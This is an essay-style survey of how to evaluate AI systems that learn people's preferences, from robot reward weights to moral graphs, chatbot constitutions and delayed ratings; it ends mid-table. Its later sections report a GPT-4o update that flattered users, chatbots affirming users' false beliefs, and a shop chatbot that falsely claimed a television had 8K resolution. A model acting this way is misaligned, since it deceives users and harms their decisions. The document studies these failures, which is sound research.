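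The test shows that the learner has captured how she chooses, but not whether her choices serve what she cares about. Checking that requires information she lacked when she chose, such as a view of the desk afterwards. A known target does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on what the teacher believes.

### When a teacher disagrees with herself

Teachers also make mistakes that they would not repeat. Suppose a teacher answers a two-way question according to her real preference 90% of the time and errs 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. If a researcher asks her twice, she gives the same answer when she is right both times (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or wrong both times (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). She agrees with herself 82% of the time. A perfect learner, which always knows her real preference, matches her recorded answers 90% of the time. More generally, if e is her error rate,

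share of recorded answers matched = e + (1 − 2e) × share of real preferences the learner gets right

| | Teacher errs 10% of the time | Teacher errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher agrees with herself | 82% | 68% |
| Perfect learner matches her answers | 90% | 80% |
| Learner that is right 90% of the time | 82% | 74% |
| Learner that guesses at random | 50% | 50% |

Errors in a person's held-out decisions lower the scores of good learners and bring those scores closer together, so a study needs more test cases to tell two good learners apart.

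The table also shows a problem with dividing a learner's accuracy by the person's own consistency, which is now a common way to report results for digital twins. If the person's error rate is 10%, a learner that gets one real preference in ten wrong matches 82% of the person's answers. The person also repeats their own answers 82% of the time, so the learner scores 100% of human consistency, and a perfect learner scores 110%. The twins' accuracy of 71.7% was 87.7% of human consistency, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. If all the questions had two options and all the errors were independent, the twins were right about people's real preferences roughly 77% of the time. Some questions may have had more than two options, so 77% is only a rough guide, but 87.7% is probably too high.

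Researchers can estimate the ceiling by asking the same people some questions twice. The dataset used in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) allows this because its 2,058 participants repeated 17 tasks in a later wave.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how stable people's choices about values are. They asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout each time. When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people in the second study gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial choices, people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on average across the two studies.

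These percentages give the share of answers that differ from a person's usual one. The chance that two answers from the same person differ is higher. If everyone departed from their usual answer 14% of the time, two answers from the same person would agree only about 76% of the time. In the second study, consistency varied a lot between people, and some almost always gave their usual answer, which raises the average agreement to about 80%.

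Misclicks do not seem to explain this. In the second study, people saw a window for confirming each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. That low rate is only moderately reassuring, because many of Wu's participants defended a choice they had not made. Asking the question again on another day is a better check than asking for confirmation.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and found similar instability, from 6% to 20% depending on the choice. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. These 404 may have been unusually conscientious, in which case the true instability is higher.

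They also trained models to predict each person's choices. The models' error rates were 5–16% higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both, and errors for the unstable group grew with time. Some people's changes looked random, while others seemed to settle on a simpler rule that considered fewer of the patients' characteristics.

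A researcher can average over a teacher's repeated answers if they differ because of random error, but if she has thought it over and changed her mind, averaging produces a preference she never held. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should then follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither, and they point out that choices alone do not reveal why someone changed. A researcher who tests a learner a week after the lessons has chosen the later preference and should say so.

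### Two measures that can both mislead

Even when the target is known, the researcher has to choose what to compare. Most robot studies measure the similarity between the learned and true weights, or the reward the robot earns under the true weights, which they often report as regret. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) showed that both measures can misjudge how well the robot will behave.

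In their example, a vehicle drives along a curved path to a goal. The user cares equally about a short path and a smooth ride, so both true weights are 0.5. Learner A estimates them as 0.4 and 0.6, and learner B as 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Cosine similarity to the true weights | Regret with the first goal | Regret with the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Learner B | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

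A and B are equally good when judged by similarity of weights. When judged by regret, A is clearly better if the vehicle is driving to the first goal, and B is better if it is driving to the second. A researcher who tested only one goal would confidently choose A or B depending on which goal they tested.

The coffee robot shows how nearly identical weights can lead to very different behaviour. If its weights for tilt and time are correct, the robot takes the detour when its laptop weight is below −0.375 and otherwise goes straight over the laptop. A laptop weight of −0.38 gives a regret of 0 and a weight of −0.37 gives a regret of 2.9, though both sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the true ones. Changing the laptop weight without crossing the threshold doesn't affect what the robot does on this desk, so weights of −0.38 and −40 both give a regret of 0.

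Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that regret can be arbitrarily large when the cosine is below 1, however close it is. They also proved that a learner that does almost perfectly in the situation it trained on can get almost no reward in another.

Those are worst cases, so the researchers also simulated three robot tasks with randomly drawn weights. The correlation between cosine similarity and the reward earned averaged 0.41 to 0.45, but ranged from below zero to above 0.9 depending on the user and the situation. The reward earned in one situation correlated with the reward earned in another at 0.44 and 0.48 for two driving tasks, and at 0.80 for a robot that serves drinks. The figures could be different for weights that a real learner produces.

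Both measures still have some use. A researcher can report them together and calculate regret over many situations instead of one. Held-out decisions need the same care because, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora note, a prediction score depends on which choices the researcher put in the test.

### Comparing whole rankings

Regret considers only the path that the robot judges best. Another approach is to see whether the learned reward ranks a whole range of behaviours, good and bad, as the person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some behaviours, and the researcher counts the pairs that the reward function puts in the same order and the pairs it puts in the opposite order. If there are no ties,

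coefficient = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and the full formula corrects for ties. It doesn't require true weights, so researchers can use it with people's own values.

Their example is a self-driving car whose reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings disagree on this pair and agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

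A weakness of the coefficient is that it counts every pair equally, however much is at stake. A reward function whose only fault was to rank staying parked above a safe trip would also get 0.67, but that car would merely stay at home, while the first car would accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing. It is therefore worth checking which pairs the learner got wrong.

Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning picked the better of two reward functions on behalf of an imaginary expert, for a simple game in which an agent looks for food and water. They chose the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it, and their workload fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing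 a simulated spacecraft. The resulting agents landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six practitioners who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who did not, and workload was again lower with it. The published figures for the group of five are what one would get if one person's reward function had worked every time and the other four had never worked.

In both studies, lower reported workload went with better results, unlike in most of the robot-teaching studies. But people could see from the coefficient how well they were doing as they worked, as the students in Bo and colleagues' study could from the accuracy display, and this could have influenced the workload they reported.

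Muslimani and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that the coefficient may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person truly believes, which is also the main weakness of held-out decisions. The coefficient also needs enough comparisons. In the food-and-water game, a ranking of 12 behaviours gave nearly the same results as a ranking of 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that in a racing simulator the coefficient was a reliable guide only with a large enough set of preferences, which came from an AI model instead of people. The game, played on a grid of 16 squares, probably needs far fewer comparisons than the simulator.

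### Choosing cases the teacher never saw

All of these measures, the trajectory alignment coefficient included, will miss the laptop if every test takes place on a bare desk.

A random sample of the situations the robot might meet is a good start, and the only simple way to estimate the robot's average performance. Bobu and colleagues, for example, tested on 10,000 random positions, and in a separate experiment tested the laptop feature with the laptop in a different place from where it had been in the lessons. But random samples easily miss rare situations. If there is a laptop on the desk in 3% of trips, a random sample of 40 trips will include no laptop about 30% of the time.

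Researchers have to search deliberately for rare faults. One method is to collect several reward functions that fit the lessons equally well and find situations in which they recommend different behaviour. Laptop weights of 0 and −4 fit the bare-desk lessons equally well but lead to different decisions about the detour once the laptop is back, so the teacher should be asked to choose in that situation. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest going further and picking the situations in which the learner does worst, which might give an upper limit on how badly it could do elsewhere.

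The behaviours should vary as well as the situations. A teacher who has only seen her robot carry coffee sensibly has had no chance to say how much she would mind if it didn't. Muslimani and colleagues generated behaviours with agents they had partly trained on different reward functions, so that people ranked several kinds of failure and not just slight variations on success.

These searches only work for features that the robot can represent. If it has no laptop feature, no two sets of weights can differ in how they treat laptops, and someone else has to think of them. Li and colleagues wrote the bread and email test cases themselves, and people in those two domains said that GPT-4's questions raised points they had not considered. A colleague who knows the teacher's office, or a language model trained on text about many offices, might well suggest a laptop. They can't guarantee a complete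 list, but they can draw on experience that the teacher and her robot lack.

The teacher needs to see what matters in the new cases when she judges them. A video of the cup from her usual chair would still hide a drip on the far side, so her answer would repeat the mistake that the test should catch. Reporting the targeted cases separately from the random ones also helps. If a robot handles 97 of 100 random trips but fails whenever there is a laptop on the desk, the overall score of 97% is accurate, but the laptop's owner can't learn about those failures from it.

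## Models of moral views, judged by participants and by outsiders

Held-out tests are harder to set up for moral questions, because a person's quick choices may not be the standard they want a learner to meet. Some researchers instead build a model or a set of principles from people's moral views, show it to people, and ask whether it is right.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. They modelled each participant's priorities, and the models then voted on who should get each donation.

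In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview people about how a chatbot should handle difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph" that records people's values and shows which values participants judged wiser in a given situation.

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used reasons and values that people had written down to draw up a constitution, a short list of principles for training a chatbot.

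| | Food charity | Moral graph | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the views | 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff | 500 Americans | People who had contributed to two existing datasets |
| Who judged | 15 of the same people, each judging models of their own views | The same 500 people | 51 newly recruited people |
| Whether they knew the method | Labels hidden until they had chosen | Yes, they had just gone through it | No, the constitutions were called A and B |
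| What they were asked | Which model best represented their thinking | Whether their values expressed what they cared about, and whether their value had a fair place in the graph | Which constitution they preferred for themselves, and for governing AI |
| Answers | 10 chose the learned model, 5 their own rules | 89% said yes to each | 41 and 40 preferred the new method's constitution |
| Prediction test | 50 new decisions per person | None | None for the finished constitution |

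### Choosing between two models of oneself

The food charity's participants each made 40 to 50 choices between two randomly generated organisations, described by facts such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. The learner estimated a weight for each fact from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules.

Participants who stayed to the end then answered 50 new questions. A researcher showed them both models as graphs, told them how well each had predicted their new answers, and went through every case where a model's prediction differed from their answer or from the other model's prediction. They chose between the models after this review. Hiding the labels probably made little difference because they had written one of the models themselves and might well have recognised it.

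Complete results exist for 14 people. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of their new answers and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. The learned model did better for ten people, the rules for three, and the two tied for one. This is a proper held-out test, but participants had just seen the scores when they made their choices, so those choices are not independent evidence of accuracy.

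One participant, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rules over the learned model, even though the rules predicted only 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He didn't trust his case-by-case answers and thought that policy should follow from principles. If his principles are the target, the 90% only measures how well the model copied judgments that he rejected. A member of the charity's staff chose the learned model instead. Her rules favoured poorer areas, but her answers favoured short journeys, and she decided that the answers were closer to what mattered in practice.

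Eight of the 23 people left before they could compare the models, but Lee and colleagues used everyone's models in the final algorithm. The algorithm therefore used some models to vote on behalf of people who had never approved them.

The participants who stayed generally thought taking part had made the algorithm fairer. One volunteer called it fair because everyone had contributed, but she trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty. A school dining manager thought it was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. Trusting the researchers is a sensible reason to accept a process, but it isn't evidence that the weights are right.

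Lee and colleagues also tested the algorithm without asking anyone's opinion. They ran it on 1,760 past donations and measured inequality between recipients with the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 100 means one organisation gets everything. The algorithm's allocations scored 42, compared with 68 for the staff's and 32 for random allocation. The charity wanted a more equal distribution, so this is good evidence that the algorithm would help, regardless of whose views it represents.

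### Feeling represented by a moral graph

For the moral graph, participants answered GPT-4's questions about what they pay attention to when they make a choice. GPT-4 turned the answers into a "values card" with a title and a short list. Participants then read stories written by GPT-4 in which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. A majority of yes votes added a link between the two values to the graph. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 links.

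Nobody tested whether the cards predict people's choices, and Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph. The evidence that the cards are accurate is therefore what participants said about them, and participants might have said much the same about less accurate cards.

Many participants approved cards that GPT-4 had written for someone else. When an existing card seemed to express a participant's value, the system showed them that card instead of a new one, and 95% of people felt well represented by the card they ended up with. This may be because many people share the same values, as the method assumes, or because the cards are general enough for almost anyone to accept.

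Participants were also just as willing to apply values from a different scenario (38.3% of the time) as values from their own scenario (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, which may be right, especially as the system had picked cards close to each person's own value. But if a card about a child's homework suits a question about abortion equally well, it may contain little specific to either. A simple control would show people a card chosen at random from other participants and count how many feel represented by it.

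A published transcript shows a participant approving a card that misses her point. She was a Christian who regarded abortion as murder, and she received a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users, although the graph is meant to shape a model that everyone uses. She then agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", a condition that does not appear in the card shown in the transcript.

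To compare the moral graph with another process, Klingefjord and colleagues had two groups of 300 people use Pol.is, a website where people post short comments and vote on each other's. The graph scored higher on every question about legitimacy. But no chatbot asked the Pol.is groups about their experiences and restated their answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people can feel increasingly understood by a chatbot that keeps no memory of them.

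The 89% who thought their value had a fair place in the graph had seen it next to one that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise. An appendix reports the same figure as the share of people who endorsed the winning value over their own. But someone can think their value was placed fairly without preferring the one that won.

The stories may have influenced the votes too. The researchers had GPT-4 write them to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could check this by giving other participants a story about the same two values in the reverse order. If a majority also called that change wiser, the vote would reflect the storytelling.

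### Preferring a constitution

Earlier methods infer a constitution from people's choices between chatbot answers, but a choice can have many explanations. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and got two polite requests for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one and wrote that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". The choice alone might have suggested that the annotator liked detail.

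The new method took five principles from written reasons like this one and five from a survey about what people want from AI. The older method inferred all ten from choices alone. The 51 raters saw the two constitutions in random order without learning which method produced each, so loyalty to a method or effort spent on it could not have influenced them. But they had not supplied the views, so they could not judge whether either constitution represented the people who had. Their preference for the new constitution shows that it appealed to members of the public, but not whether it was faithful to those views.

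When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the preference disappeared. The two sets did not differ significantly on personal approval or suitability for governing AI. The older method's principles scored higher on fairness and, judging by the published interval, slightly higher on resistance to distortion.

Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people who see two lists side by side notice what one of them is missing. The older list was almost entirely about clear, detailed and polite answers, and the new one also covered truth, harm and bias. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new list.

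Much of this broader coverage probably came from the survey, which the older method did not use. The experiment therefore can't show how much the written reasons contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the new constitution with one built from only the choices and the survey.

The researchers also trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and bias. On 100 provocative prompts, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the model with the new constitution and 37% from the other. This suggests the new constitution leads to safer behaviour, but not that it matches anyone's values more closely. Bell and colleagues call the new constitution only a candidate, which the people affected should discuss and ratify.

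### Accurate or legitimate

People's endorsement of a model might support the claim that it is accurate, meaning that it would decide new cases as they would. It might instead support the claim that the process is legitimate, meaning that the people affected have good reason to accept its decisions, including those they dislike.

A process can be accurate without being accepted, and vice versa. Suppose a company could predict a town's votes from shopping records with 95% accuracy, and the town cancelled its election and used the predictions instead. Few people would accept the result. Yet in an ordinary election, people accept a winner who will often make decisions they wouldn't.

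Endorsement bears more directly on legitimacy than on accuracy, because acceptance by the people affected is part of what makes a process legitimate. To judge a model's accuracy, people have to compare it with decisions they have not yet made, and the kidney-allocation interviews described below suggest that people may not describe even their recent decisions well.

Who was asked matters even for legitimacy. The people who eat the charity's food had no vote, and staff at shelters and pantries spoke for them. On average, participants gave the charity's own staff 46% of the voting power, shared among three employees. Klingefjord and colleagues say they did not ask whether people thought an appropriate group had been consulted, or what the public thinks of a model that follows the graph.

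What people are able to ask for also matters. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied San Francisco's system for assigning children to schools. Families ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm satisfied the rankings as efficiently as it could. Many parents firmly defended their lists as the best reflection of their child's interests. But a family without a car could not easily choose a distant school, and families could not use the ranking to ask the city to improve the school nearby. Segregation got worse, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system. An accurate record of what people prefer among the available options can miss what they most want to change.

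### What participants say the models miss

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to explain who should get a kidney. Many earlier projects, including the one at the food charity, used linear models, which are weighted sums like the coffee robot's reward. Half of those interviewed reasoned in ways that do not fit a linear model.

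Several participants cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it approached the five to ten years that patients typically survive on dialysis. Others cared only about young dependants, or ignored any difference that seemed small.

A linear model can't represent the first of these rules. Suppose, for illustration, that having any dependants counts for as much as four extra years of life, and that further dependants add nothing. A linear model has to give every dependant the same weight, w, measured in years.

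| Choice | Person's choice | What the linear model needs |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 dependant, 12 years. B: 2 dependants, 10 years | A | w below 2 |
| C: 1 dependant, 10 years. D: no dependants, 13 years | C | w above 3 |

No weight satisfies both conditions, so the model will get one of these patients wrong however many questions the person answers.

The interviews also suggest that people may endorse an inaccurate description of themselves. When the researchers showed participants five decision strategies, many said that adding up weighted priorities best matched their own approach. But they could not give exact weights, and the reasons they had just given often involved thresholds and exceptions. Some may have been recommending a policy rather than describing what they did.

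Reasons given in an interview are not a perfect guide either. Some of Wu's participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, which can represent thresholds, but linear models still predicted people's answers best, perhaps because each person had answered too few questions to train a more flexible model.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some decisions. Seventeen wanted any use of AI to be cautious, and many wanted a human to make the final decision. A person can therefore think a model represents them fairly well and still not want it to decide for them.

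### Asking people who did not take part

An outside rater did not teach the learner and does not know which method produced the output. Of the rating components set out earlier, this removes the effects of the teacher's effort and of expectations about the method, but not the effect of fluent writing. Outputs can also reveal their origin through length or style, so researchers should ask raters at the end to guess which method produced each one. If there are two methods and raters guess right much more than half the time, the blinding failed.

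*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from both participants and outsiders. Its system, the Habermas Machine, reads about five people's written opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It drafts many group statements, predicts how each person would rank them, and returns the winner of this simulated election. The researchers designed it to maximise the group's approval, so a high approval rating shows that the training worked but is weak evidence of anything else.

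In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and earned a bonus for statements that the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Then 155 people from outside the groups compared the two kinds of statement.

| Question for the outside raters | Result |
|---|---|
| Clearer and more informative | AI better (p = 0.001) |
| Less illogical | AI better (p = 0.022) |
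| Less like the writer's own opinion | AI better (p = 0.028) |
| Captures the majority view | AI better (p = 0.037) |
| Fair summary of the opinions | No significant difference |
| Includes the minority view | No significant difference |
| Polarising | No significant difference |

With seven questions, only the first result would survive a standard correction for multiple tests. The outside ratings are therefore good evidence that the AI wrote more clearly, but much weaker evidence that it represented the group better. The article's summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities that outsiders rated higher.

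Participants also wrote critiques of the winning statement, and about two-thirds of the time they preferred the version revised in response. People might have favoured the revision because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues had 245 new participants write critiques and then rank statements from two systems, only one of which had read the critiques. They still gave higher ranks to the statements that used their critiques. The other system was in effect a sham learner, and the comparison with it makes effort justification an unlikely explanation.

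The researchers also analysed the text of the statements. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. Some people would call that a bias and others a safeguard, but a designer would want to know about it either way, and the participants' preference for the revisions did not reveal it.

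### Experts, lay panels and AI judges

Studies with several raters usually report how far they agree. For two raters, a common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each approve 80% of outputs, they will agree 68% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Low agreement on a factual question suggests careless raters or a vague question, but on a moral question it may mean that people disagree about the answer.

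Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if polished writing misleads every rater on a fifth of the outputs, even a panel of a thousand can be right at most 80% of the time, and its members will all agree on those outputs.

Experts can reduce this problem where there are facts to check. Bowman and colleagues tested an early version of this approach in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In their design, non-experts answer questions with help from an unreliable model, and experts check the answers at the end. The test used questions with known answers instead of experts. People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone.

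Wen and colleagues used the same approach more recently, comparing people's verdicts with known answers before and after training. Research on debate gives non-experts a different kind of help, in which two models argue for opposite answers. All of these studies need an answer key or an expert reliable enough to replace one.

Experts have their own values on moral questions. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. A kidney specialist can say how long a transplant is likely to last, but has no special authority on whether parents should get priority. A lay panel is better for finding out whether the public would accept a policy, provided the panel includes the kinds of people the policy affects.

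AI judges are inexpensive enough to rate everything. Bell and colleagues used one to decide which of two answers better followed a given principle, which is a narrower and safer question than which answer is better. But many AI judges were trained on human ratings and may have picked up the human raters' preference for fluent or agreeable text. Shapira and colleagues' results for public reward models are consistent with this. Naveed and Fain hid the source of the text from their AI grader, but that does not reduce such a preference.

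Researchers can test whether tone or agreement with the user affects an AI judge's scores by giving it the same answer twice, once in plain wording and once with a confident tone or a sentence agreeing with the user. They should also include pairs in which the less polished answer is the correct one. If the confident tone or the agreement raises the score, a high rating from the AI judge is weak support for a high rating from the teacher, because the same wording may have caused both.

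### What an outsider cannot see

The main objection to outside raters is that they can't see a private preference, which was also the objection raised earlier to an outside judge of spills. An outsider who marks the coffee robot down for carrying a full cup over a laptop may not know that the laptop is broken and that the teacher doesn't mind.

The objection is decisive for some targets and hardly matters for others.

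| Target | Can an outsider judge it? | What the judgment requires |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a factual claim is true | Yes | Sources, time and often expertise |
| Whether an argument is sound | Yes | The full argument and the relevant facts |
| Whether a text is clear | Yes | Readers like the intended ones |
| Whether a statement sums up written opinions fairly | Yes | All the opinions |
| Whether a model follows a person's stated rules | Usually | The rules and a range of cases |
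| What the person would choose in a new case | No | That person's own choice |
| Whether the people affected accept a process | No | Those people, including any who took no part |

An outsider can still help with private preferences if the researcher provides a record of what the teacher said and chose, and asks whether the robot's behaviour fits that record rather than whether the robot behaved well. The outsider then needs no opinion about laptops, and may notice a mismatch that the teacher missed because the robot moved so smoothly. But if the teacher gave all her lessons on a bare desk, the record will not mention a laptop, and someone will have to ask her about laptops.

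## Deployed systems and delayed checks

A delayed check is a rating or measurement that a researcher takes after the consequences of the learner's behaviour have become known. The coffee teacher gave the robot seven out of seven after her lessons on a bare desk. If a researcher phoned her a week later, when the laptop was back on the desk and the robot had carried several full cups over it, she would probably give a lower score, and nobody would have had to think of laptops beforehand. The delay helps only if the consequence has happened by then and she has noticed it. If the laptop had stayed in the other room all week, she would give the robot another seven.

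### An update that users liked

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

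| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, mostly in tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The company followed the users' judgment despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

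OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the old version. User feedback, which had favoured the update before release, now counted against it. OpenAI does not explain the reversal. People may have tired of the flattery after a few days, which would support using delayed ratings. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the full release may have reached people who disliked flattery from the first reply. The people who complained may also have been different from those who pressed thumbs-up.

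The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against flattery that annoys users after a week, but it won't help much when the chatbot confirms a false belief that the user never has reason to question, because that user may stay satisfied indefinitely. A sycophancy test can catch the false confirmation whether or not the user is satisfied.

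### What Claude's users rated highly

A much larger record of real use comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might weaken a person's own judgement in any of three ways: the chatbot encourages a false belief, the user hands over a moral judgement, or the user hands over a decision or action that depends on their values, such as what to write to an estranged brother.

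To protect privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three risks and looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe rating was for potential false belief, at 0.076%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of any type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

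The larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except those the human graded severe. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

For the ratings they turned to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

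| What the model found in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted, or judged, against their own values | Well below average |

The data do not establish why the risky conversations pleased people, but the transcripts suggest it was because users mostly got what they asked for. They sought confirmation of a suspicion, a verdict on a partner or a message ready to send, and they seldom objected to the replies. The chatbot's most common way of encouraging a false belief was to agree with one the user already had. The topic of conversation does not seem to explain the pattern, which was consistent across topics. Sharma and colleagues add that people may have a strong wish to defer to someone.

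The difference between the last two rows is the most relevant result for delayed checks. Some users cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of beliefs the chatbot had endorsed, and most of them kept those beliefs. Others sent a message the chatbot had drafted and came back saying "it wasn't me". Both groups had acted on the chatbot's output, but approval was low only where people had recognised the mistake.

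However, the last row is partly circular. The model often identified these cases from expressions of regret, and someone who writes that they regret something is more likely to press thumbs-down. It would be more convincing to find out in some other way whose actions had gone badly and then look at their ratings.

Each transcript in these records stands alone, so if a user acts on the advice and never reopens the conversation, the records don't show what happened. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that a chatbot drafted, 400 come to regret it, and 5% of those return to say so. The records would show only 20 of the 400 cases. This is why Sharma and colleagues treat their counts of actual harm as a probable lower bound. The users who rate replies are also a small, self-selected group, as they were in Meta's experiment with hearts. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful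 reply.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would share the users' preferences. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over someone's judgement, drew 32 replies to each, and selected replies with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of bad replies. Such a reward model seems safer than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which fits OpenAI's account that user ratings diluted its main reward signal, but it was not actively protective.

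### Ratings before and after the consequences

Liang and colleagues built the delay into training with a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They tested it mainly in a simulated shop, where every purchase has a result that can be checked.

A customer needs a product with one essential feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and in some cases also wants the lowest price. The shop has three models. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of each, though some features are marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. After the conversation the customer buys one of the three or leaves, and the researchers score the result:

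- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the essential feature scores −1.
- Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price at which the shop offers it, divided by the price paid.

In one example, a customer was choosing among three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. They were worth 1 and 0.77 to the customer, respectively. The third cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the third television had 8K resolution and was the best value, and the customer bought it.

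The training data came from a large language model playing the customer. It visited two shops and said which had served it better. For one version of the chatbot, it judged straight after the conversations, and for the other, it judged after making its purchase and learning whether the product had the essential feature. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons and used them in otherwise ordinary RLHF.

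With immediate judgements, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of their purchases fell to −0.71. On average, they would have been better off buying nothing. An average that low means at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed. With hindsight judgements, the true value was +0.18 and satisfaction was 0.41. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

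The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each version of the chatbot. Each participant got a requirement for a product, asked about features or prices, received replies the chatbot had written beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

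| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
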